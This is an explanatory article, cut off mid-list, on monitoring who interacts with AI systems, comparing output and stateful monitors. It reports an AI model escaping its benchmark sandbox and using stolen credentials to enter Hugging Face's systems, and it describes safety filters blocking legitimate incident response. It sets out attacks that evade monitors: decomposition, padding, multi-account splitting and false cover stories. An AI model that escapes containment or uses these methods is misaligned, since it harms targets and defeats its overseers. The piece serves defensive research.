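# Monitoring who or what interacts with an AI system, not only what the system does

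## What does it mean to monitor who or what interacts with an AI system?

Interaction monitoring tracks who or what sends requests, messages or documents to an AI system, and how those senders behave over time. Companies that run AI systems monitor their use to detect misuse, attacks and malfunctions, but much of this monitoring looks at content, using software to check whether a request or an answer is harmful. Banks and computer security teams tracked the behavior of customers and network users long before language models existed. The practice has become more pressing with AI agents, because they take in text from many parties besides the person who gave them the task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls software tools and acts on the results.

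The parties that interact with an AI system fall into three groups: callers, other agents and input sources. A caller is the person, organisation or program that sends a request to the provider, which is the company that runs the model and answers. Other agents may send messages in the middle of a task, for instance to negotiate a price. An input source is anything other than the caller whose text reaches the model, such as a web page, an email, a tool result or stored memory. The groups overlap somewhat, since an agent that sends its own request is also a caller.

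*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) represents each message as a triple (s, r, c) of sender, receiver and content. A content filter can work with c alone, but interaction monitoring needs s and a way to tell whether messages sent at different times came from the same party. Identifying the sender is most of the difficulty, because real logs record only an account name or network address, and someone has to infer the person or organisation behind it.

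### The path of one request

Suppose a customer of a travel agency asks the agency's online assistant to move a flight. The agency wrote the assistant, but a provider runs the model behind it.

Customers reach the agency first, so it can record a login, a payment card, an IP address (the network address of the customer's connection), the type of device and the time of each message, and it keeps these records itself. A provider holds similar records on people who use its own chatbot. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists names, dates of birth, payment details, IP addresses, device identifiers, times of access and the prompts themselves. The policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers through its application programming interface (API), which software such as the agency's assistant uses to send requests.

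On that channel, the provider's record starts from a key, a secret string that ties each request to the agency's account. The provider can log the key, the timing, the volume and the bill, but it can't distinguish individual travellers unless the agency passes on some identifying information. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, which the application makes by hashing a username or email address (running it through a one-way function) so that the request doesn't include the user's name. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. If the application supplies identifiers, OpenAI can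 block one end user instead of the whole organisation. The record can also include a declared purpose, since OpenAI runs a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted service.

The agency can also monitor its own traffic. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends that applications check for repeated near-duplicates of refused requests and for sudden changes in a session's apparent purpose.

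Sometimes another company sits between the application and the model provider. It may be a documented gateway, which can forward the end user's identifier, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes. It may also be a relay, which resells access to a model by passing its customers' requests through its own accounts, so the provider's log shows the relay. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a class of relays they call shadow APIs, which bypass regional restrictions and do not document their route to the model. Starting from code that accompanied conference papers, they found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17. Many customers have ordinary reasons to use these services, such as price or living in a country that the provider does not serve. A relay also hides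 from its customers which model they are using. The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 45.83% failed a check on whether the model was the one advertised.

A provider can connect today's request with last week's only if someone has kept a record of last week's. Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models from June 9, 2026, with exceptions for some eligible organisations. On Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, the retained data stays with the cloud company. Two newer arrangements separate storing the data from analysing it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one in which the customer can store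 the activity data in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of it and send flags to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity but not the prompts that triggered it.

Once the request reaches the model, a developer can monitor the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, its intermediate written reasoning and its outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The provider holds these records, which describe the processing in great detail but contain little information about who requested it.

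To move the flight, the assistant looks up the booking, opens an email from the airline and calls the airline's rebooking service. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that some parties see more of this activity than others. The deployer, which operates the agent and serves it to users, can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Here, the deployer is the agency. A tool provider such as the airline sees only the calls to its own service, and may not know that an agent made them unless the agent carries an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that this identifier could come with an "agent card" stating the agent's permissions and goals, which would let the airline check the request against the agent's declared purpose.

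For the email, the agency's log can include the sender's address, the time of retrieval and the text. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose tracking this kind of provenance so that an agent's permitted actions can depend on where its inputs came from. If another agent answers at the airline's end, the agency has the same problem tracing that agent's messages, and the airline may have the only record of who operates it.

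By the end of the task, the agency can identify the traveller, the provider can identify the agency, and the airline has a booking that was changed at a program's request. An investigator would need records from all three to trace the whole chain.

### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Identifying a party means picking out which account or agent it is. Authenticating it means testing its claim to that identity, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorising it means deciding what it may do. Attribution comes afterwards and is a judgement, held with a stated confidence, about which actor was behind an interaction. Booth and colleagues put identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings in their questions to industry. Another heading covers auditing and non-repudiation, which means having evidence good enough that a party cannot later deny an action.

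The separation is useful when a key is stolen. The provider can correctly identify the account, authenticate the key and confirm that the account has permission to make the request, but still be wrong to attribute the request to the account's owner. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A similar problem can occur without theft when the right agent, with permission to send email, follows an instruction on a web page to send one.

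A developer can also work out who is behind accounts that it failed to identify at sign-up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns by fraudulent accounts to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence, citing correlated IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice from banking, verifies a customer's legal identity before or during service. It covers identification and authentication, but not what the customer does next. Some companies use the phrase more loosely. OpenAI's know-your-customer advice to developers starts with registration and login, with a credit card or identity card as a way to reduce risk further.

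### Output monitoring and interaction monitoring

Output monitoring evaluates a system's answers and actions, usually one request or conversation at a time. It often screens incoming requests too. The table compares it with interaction monitoring.

| | Output monitoring | Interaction monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What is observed | Requests, answers, an agent's actions | Accounts, keys, payment methods, network addresses, timing, agents' identities, origins of documents |
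| Over what span | One request or one conversation | Days to months, often across several accounts |
| What it catches | Harm visible in the content or action, whoever is behind it | Repeated probing, coordinated accounts, stolen credentials, inputs from untrusted origins |
| What it misses | Harm that shows only across many requests or accounts | A first offence from an account with a clean record; actors whose accounts nothing connects |

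A stateless monitor judges only the current request, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier ones. Interaction monitoring needs state to follow behaviour over time, but a provider can add state without doing any interaction monitoring. For example, a monitor that reads a conversation from the start is stateful, yet it may have no information about who is conversing.

Output monitoring can also catch an attack without any knowledge of its source. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, using a language model to write the agents' replies and many of the tool results, and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. On attacks hidden in tool results, monitors that judged the agent's action reached an AUC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, about the level of guessing. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly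 chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Simulated transcripts are probably easier to judge than live traffic, as the researchers expect of benchmarks, but what an output monitor judges clearly makes a large difference to its accuracy.

The attack in that test was prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in an input source as if its user had given them. The benchmark's other attack is the decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. Pramod and colleagues use a slightly narrower version that sends all the pieces (three to thirteen, with a median of seven) to one agent in one transcript, so a monitor of that transcript has access to every piece.

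Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Adversarial distillation means collecting a model's outputs at scale and without permission to train another model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the copy may acquire the capabilities without the safety measures. Adversarial distillation is hard to detect from a single request. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for careful data analysis looks ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

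Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that look independent but that one actor controls. Linkage is the evidence that ties them together, such as a shared payment method or synchronised timing. Relays complicate linkage because they put many unrelated customers behind the same accounts. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

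Every monitor also wrongly flags some harmless requests or accounts, and the share it flags is called its false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would raise 10,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore compare monitors by how much they catch at a fixed false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues set their ceiling at 10%, which is workable in a benchmark but would overwhelm the reviewers of a large service.

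### Where the practice comes from

The oldest model comes from finance, where the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) treats the Act as a precedent for AI, arguing that deliberate misuse calls for monitoring of individual users as well as oversight of systems and developers. Financial regulators also use linkage. Chan and colleagues note that the US derivatives regulator collects identifying information on large traders so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. In computer security, intrusion detection software similarly monitors networks by reading logs of logins and traffic, and it raises an alarm when an account departs from its usual behaviour.

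Machine learning researchers took up the idea around 2019, for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it, and an attacker who cannot inspect the model typically searches for one by sending many nearly identical images in a row. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping each account's recent queries. The detector turned every new image into a short numerical code and measured the code's average distance from the nearest codes in that account's history. If the distance fell below a threshold, the service would cancel the account. The paper set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate.

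They scored the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would have to open before succeeding, assuming that each account requires something hard to obtain, such as a valid card or phone number. The strength of the defence therefore depends roughly on how hard it is to open a new account, which makes identity part of the defence from the beginning. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, later derived upper limits on what such defences can detect and analysed the trade-off between detection and false positives.

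With the arrival of AI agents, discussion of monitoring widened from queries to the parties involved. In 2024, Chan and colleagues argued for "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to provide it. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed to several technical proposals for agent identity, all too new for anyone to say whether they would work at scale. In its February 2026 draft, NIST was still asking what metadata an agent's identity should contain. It limited its first project to agents inside enterprises and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

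## Why is it not enough to watch requests and outputs?

There are three main arguments for looking beyond requests and outputs. The same words can be harmless from one caller and harmful from another. Outputs that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Some attacks are visible only in the volume and repetition of requests.

### The same words from different callers

In *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable*, lemonhope (2023) argues that nobody can recognise misuse from a single request. For example, the code that tests a company's own firewall can also find the holes in somebody else's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come before a repair or a break-in. OpenAI concedes there that its restrictions have got in the way of legitimate security work, and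 it responded with a pilot programme that grants wider access on the basis of identity and trust.

These restrictions can hinder defenders, as they did in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After finding an intruder in its production systems, the company wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It tried commercial models first, but according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

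Human experts have the same difficulty when they know too little about the caller. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts helped sort requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups. They discussed the borderline cases because the right label often depended on missing details about authorisation. The final set has 50 requests in each group by design, so it can't show how common ambiguous requests are in real traffic.

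Callers can explain who they are, but a monitor that reads only text can't check the explanation. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested five models on 50 cybersecurity tasks, with and without a short introduction in which the user claimed, for example, to be testing a client's systems or doing a lab assignment. Three of the models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without an introduction, but only 20.8% to 50.6% with one. Opus 5.5 refused every risky request throughout, but it answered 53.4% of acceptable requests without an introduction and only 37.0% to 50.7% with one. The same unverified claims made one model easier to misuse and another less helpful to people who might have been telling the truth.

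### How often a flag is right

Knowing the caller also changes how much weight a monitor's warning deserves. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged request really is harmful:

P(harmful | flag) = P(harmful) × P(flag | harmful) / P(flag)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of harmful requests.

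| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds of harm by 90 (the 90% catch rate divided by the 1% false-positive rate), so the result depends on the odds before the flag. Information about the caller can change those odds a lot. If 1 in 10 requests is harmful among accounts that share a payment card with several accounts the provider has banned, the provider can act on a flag from such an account with some confidence. Doing the same to a random customer from the first row would be reckless.

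The table uses the same classifier error rate for everyone, which is probably unrealistic. Incident responders paste in real attack commands, so the classifier might wrongly flag half of their requests. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 of their requests were harmful, only about 0.2% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Cutting the catch rate to 70% lowered the share of correct alarms only to 58%, so that share depended far more on false alarms than on missed attacks. Axelsson expected staff to stop trusting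 a system once half its alarms were false, although his evidence came from factories and power stations, not computer security.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag people who match a set number of suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches cuts false alarms very quickly, but it eventually excludes real targets too, which offsets some of the gain.

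Outsiders do not know which row of the table describes a real AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, rather than typical ones. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report gives no overall figures for the scale of misuse.

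### Harm in the combination

The second argument is that permissible outputs can combine into an impermissible one, even if a monitor judges every answer correctly. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described this technique and called it "mosaic prompting". The paper concluded that better language models would not solve the problem of filtering, and that developers should treat it as a computer security problem.

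A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure the harm. Instead of asking whether any answer was forbidden, they asked how much closer the attacker had come to forbidden knowledge. If p is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before the exchange, and p′ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p)

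A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 2 (with natural logarithms). A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with a safety filter on both the requests and the answers. They compared decomposition with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. With one small model as the attacker, leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 with decomposition and 0.43 with the jailbreak. Decomposition also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, decomposition's advantage with the same attacker was small enough to be due to chance.

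*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extended the idea to several models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and a weaker model that refuses less often did the rest. On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The gain was smaller with other weak models. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. Another language model graded the results, and all of these models are now old. Still, the experiment shows that a provider's model can contribute to harm without producing a harmful output, because the harmful step happens on a model that the provider cannot monitor.

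A provider could try to prevent this by giving away less in each answer. Glukhov and colleagues analyzed a service that does so by sometimes returning nothing. To keep the expected leakage per answer below a limit ε, the service can give a real answer with probability at most ε divided by the largest leakage any one question could cause. If that largest leakage is 1 and the limit is 0.1, the service answers one question in ten, and honest users lose 90% of its value on the questions affected. In the simplest case, k questions can leak k times as much as one, so keeping the total for ten questions within the same limit means answering only one in a hundred. The guarantee therefore depends on how many questions the attacker can ask, and a provider can cap that number only if it can count the questions that come from one party.

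*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives two real-world examples. Before a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but never how to build a bomb. A shooting enthusiast might have asked the same questions, so even a monitor with his whole history might not have raised an alarm. In the second, clearer example, people applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models for cover letters and interview answers, which are ordinary requests unless the provider can connect them to the fraud.

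When a harmful task is split into pieces, the information a monitor needs depends on where the pieces appear. If they are all in one conversation, that conversation is enough. If they are spread over several weeks, the monitor needs a record of the account's activity, and if they are spread over several accounts, it also needs a way to link those accounts.

### Volume and repetition

In the third type of attack, no clever combination is necessary, and the number of requests is itself the evidence, as with adversarial distillation.

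The search for a jailbreak can leave a similar trail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how testers attacked several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against the oldest version, the testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries, about one per 53,000. Against two newer versions, they found about one per 113,000. These averages cover whole groups of testers, but they suggest that a provider who can connect an attacker's failed attempts has many chances to notice the search before it succeeds. An attacker who uses someone else's finished jailbreak leaves no such trail.

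High volume is also normal for many customers. A company that sorts invoices may send a million nearly identical requests a month. A provider has to compare the traffic with the account's past behaviour and stated purpose, and neither is in the text of the current request.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 illustrates parts of all three arguments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

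The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking credentials, that looked legitimate in isolation. The overall plan stayed in that software, so Claude did the tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Anthropic does not describe what it knew at the time about the people behind the accounts, but a provider could have tried to check their claim about their employer.

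Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, and Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as they identified them. By then the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

In response, the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started work on early detection and on ways to investigate large distributed operations. It has not published the signals or thresholds that led it to detect the campaign, so outsiders can't judge how much sooner a better classifier, or a better check on who or what was sending the requests, would have stopped it.

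### What output monitoring does well

A monitor that ignores who the caller is helps when the caller appears trustworthy. Axelsson lists outsiders with stolen passwords and insiders who abuse their privileges among the threats that intrusion detection should catch. A provider that relaxes its checks for trusted customers makes both kinds of attack easier. An output monitor applies the same standard to a hijacked account as to any other, and it can stop a new account's first harmful request.

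Watching requests and outputs also requires no personal data about the caller, such as a name or a long history, although the text itself may well contain private details. This is a considerable advantage because conversations with an AI system can expose intimate thoughts and relationships in a way that bank records do not, as de Mello Barreto notes. lemonhope thought that an AI that knew its users well enough to judge their motives would be a "privacy nightmare".

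Catching a model's own errors requires monitoring what the model does, because there may be no malicious caller to find. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the attack, so a check on the caller would have found OpenAI running its own test. Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran this test without its usual production classifiers. It also reviews three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems from a test that their prompt described as an offline simulation.

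The method has also become cheaper and more accurate. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found one technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Providers can also make a mistaken flag less harmful. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model, which hurts an innocent customer much less than losing the account.

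### Would better classifiers or more context be enough?

These improvements support the objection that providers may not need to know who is asking if classifiers keep getting better and read more context. The older system in Cunningham and colleagues' tests judged requests and answers separately, and attackers could disguise each to look harmless alone. A classifier that read each answer together with the conversation before it cut the rate of serious flaws by about half. Fewer false alarms also help. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the same 90% catch rate as before, 1.8% of flags would be right when 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. That is about twenty times the share in the first row of the table, but about 98 flags in 100 would still be wrong.

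No classifier can separate two callers who send identical text. It flags the text just as often when a defender sends it as when an attacker does, so a flag doesn't make it any more likely that the sender is an attacker. How much this matters depends on the subject. Hardly anyone has a harmless need for detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, so a good classifier can settle most of those cases from the content. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use many of the same tools, so the caller's identity and authorisation matter much more.

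Wider context helps with attacks spread over many requests. But once the context extends beyond one conversation, the monitor has to work out which conversations belong together, and that is already interaction monitoring. lemonhope gives the example of a shopper who buys duct tape, zip ties, prepaid phones and large sacks. A cashier might be suspicious of all four in one basket. If the shopper buys them on separate trips, the shop needs a lasting identifier for the shopper and a log of purchases to notice anything, and someone has to be willing to connect the purchases and act.

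Even unlimited computing power would not remove the need for outside information. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) proves that no analysis of the requests alone can reveal whether apparently separate users are pooling their answers elsewhere. The proof does not cover independent evidence of identity or authorisation, which adds information the requests lack.

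## How can a monitor catch an attack spread over many requests?

When a new request arrives, a stateful monitor stores something about it, combines this with a summary of earlier requests, checks whether the summary needs a closer look, and then allows or blocks the request. The closer look usually comes from a judge, a language model that reads the collected evidence and returns a verdict. Pramod and colleagues describe any such monitor by which part of the history it reads, how often it runs, and how it scores suspicion. The operator sets a threshold, and the first score to reach it triggers the block.

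The simplest design would give the judge the whole history every time. This takes a lot of compute, and in at least one experiment the judge was also less accurate with the whole history than with a well-chosen selection from it. Much of the research is therefore about what to keep.

### The first detectors, for images

The image detector that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019 already had most of these parts. It stored a code of 256 numbers for each image instead of the image itself, which saved space and reduced the privacy risk of keeping customers' pictures. A neural network trained to give similar codes to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy produced the codes. The detector compared each new code with the 50 nearest in the account's history and banned the account, without consulting a judge, if they were too close. Chen and colleagues estimated that a customer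 who sent 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes of storage, which would cost about $0.14 a month.

Two standard attacks set off the detector 288 and 6,377 times on average before producing one adversarial example. The researchers' most effective attack against their own detector still set it off 97 times, so an attacker would have needed about 97 accounts.

According to *Blacklight* (2020), the 2019 detector reset itself after each detection and caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. The Blacklight system instead keeps one store for all customers and rejects any query that closely resembles an earlier one, whoever sent it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four detectors, two that kept a history for each account and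 two that used a shared store. Against the best of them, attacks that adapted to the detector raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. Against the 2019 detector, the attack that needed the fewest accounts used an average of only two.

Feng and colleagues also changed the detectors' settings. This forced attackers to send more queries, but the extra queries would have cost only $1 to $18 at commercial prices. Tightening the similarity threshold also flags more ordinary customers, a trade-off that Hooda and colleagues analysed.

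Similarity between requests is a weaker clue in a decomposition attack, because the pieces of a split task may look quite different. Monitors for language models needed another way to choose which requests to keep.

### A benchmark of split questions

To test such monitors, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a well-protected model refuses and a weak model can't answer. An attacker would have no reason to split up a question that the protected model would answer directly or that the weak model could answer alone.

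GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous, and the new questions then had to pass three filters. First, several strong models had to agree on the answer, as a stand-in for correctness, which left 4,042 questions. Next, safety-trained Claude models had to refuse the question, which left 1,227. Finally, two weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. That left 50 biology questions, along with a separate set of 15 on cybersecurity.

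In the attack, a weak model splits each question into pieces, sends them to the strong model and works out an answer from the replies. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked the biology questions directly. The attacker got 50.6% right by splitting the questions, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak.

The gap between 1.3% and 50.6% overstates how much GPT-5 helped, because on a multiple-choice test a refusal scores worse than a guess. When the weak model also answered the pieces itself, it got between 28% and 33% right, so GPT-5's answers added about 20 percentage points. The benefit depends on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help, though other large open models improved.

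The pieces of the attack were hard to recognise when judged one at a time. A classifier that Brown and colleagues trained on examples of this attack still reached an AUC of only 0.76, where 0.5 is random guessing. The same training gave an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreaks.

### The rolling window and the buffer

Brown and colleagues then tried two ways for the monitor to take earlier requests into account. With a rolling window, the judge reads the user's most recent requests. They assumed about 30 would fit, since a judge can read only a limited amount of text at once. With a buffer, a classifier scores every request for harmfulness, and the system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.

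Padding an attack with harmless requests defeats the window but not the buffer. Suppose, for example, that each has room for four requests. An attacker sends three pieces, A, B and C, which score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45, all too low to trigger a block. The attacker also sends five harmless requests between A and B and five more between B and C, each scoring 0.10 or less.

| After request | Newest piece | Window (last four requests) | Buffer (four highest scores) |
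|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 7 | B | B and three harmless requests | A, B and two harmless requests |
| 13 | C | C and three harmless requests | A, B, C and one harmless request |

The judge that reads the window never gets more than one piece at a time, while the judge that reads the buffer has all three by the end. More padding wouldn't push any of them out of the buffer, because a request that scores 0.10 can't displace one that scores 0.40.

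This works only if the pieces of the attack score higher than most of the user's other requests. A piece that scored 0.05 would soon drop out of the buffer. A security tester, however, might fill the buffer with suspicious-looking requests during ordinary work.

In the tests, each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 requests. If the judge classified the buffer as harmful, the system denied the user's later requests. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a much smaller judge, it raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer seems to work well only with a model that can reason about how the requests fit together.

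The buffer also worked well against padding, where an attacker hides harmful requests among harmless ones. At a setting that caught 90% of attacks, 13% to 19% of its flags were correct, whether 1 in 10 of the attacker's requests was harmful or 1 in 4,000. For the classifier that judged requests one at a time, the share of correct flags fell from 16% to almost zero as the harmful share shrank. Still, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong, which is far too many for automatic bans.

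### Reading everything, or keeping an inventory

Some models now accept millions of words at once, so a judge could in principle read the full history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared judges that read one session at a time, every message from all sessions in order, or a buffer of 50 highly ranked messages. The comparison used two sets of 54 scenarios. In the second set, a program had softened the wording, and 12 scenarios showed no sign of an attack in any single session.

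The session-by-session judge and the full-history judge both lost about half their recall (the share of attacks caught) between the first set and the second. Only the judge with the buffer kept its recall. The full history fitted easily within the model's context limit, so the difficulty was picking out the few messages that mattered. The experiment was small and used one family of models. It also treated the ranking rule as a black box, so it is better evidence that selecting the right messages helps than of how to select them.

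Azarafrooz draws attention to a running cost as well. A model can reuse its earlier computation for the opening part of a text if that part hasn't changed. When new messages reshuffle the buffer, the model has to process it again. The benchmark's overall score therefore combines accuracy with stability:

score = 0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × stability

Here F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the share of attacks caught before their final harmful action. Stability measures how much of the start of the buffer stays in the same order.

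Another weakness of a buffer is that the system has to rank each piece when it arrives, before its importance is clear. A copied login page may be harmless until the same customer also obtains an email that leads people to it. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) proposed keeping an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first divide each known type of attack into components. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each component as present or absent. The system then merges the new marks with the old ones, so a component stays in the inventory once the user has obtained it.

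Suppose an attack has four components and three sessions produce the marks 1000, 0010 and 1000. The inventory is then 1010, or two of the four components, which would trigger a flag if the operator had set the threshold at half. Sessions that are harmless or only repeat components already recorded don't change the inventory.

Isak and Dressman first measured how much separate sessions help an attacker. Across nine models and two harmful tasks, the average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% when the task was split into pieces within one conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own session. Some models showed no meaningful increase.

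They then tested the detectors on 336 cases. Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, a buffer of 20 messages caught 72.0%, and a judge that read each session separately caught 44.6%. Most of the improvement over the judge came from using any history. The two designs that used history differed more when the researchers flooded it with copies of one attack session. With 25 copies, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. With 15 copies or fewer, the buffer did no worse than with none.

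Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken into components. Its inventory also never shrinks, so a web design agency might collect login pages, email templates and hosting instructions over years of honest work and be wrongly flagged. The harmless test cases were public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so they give little indication of how often that would happen.

### Following an attack across accounts

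The per-user buffer and the inventory both assume that the attacker keeps to one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor without that assumption and an attack built to test it. In the attack, a weaker model supervises a hacking exercise and passes the pieces to GPT-5.2 agents on separate accounts. On ten hard exercises, the supervisor solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. At a modest false-positive rate, an ordinary monitor caught this attack about 20% of the time, but caught nearly every attack that kept the pieces in one conversation.

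Their monitor processes each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
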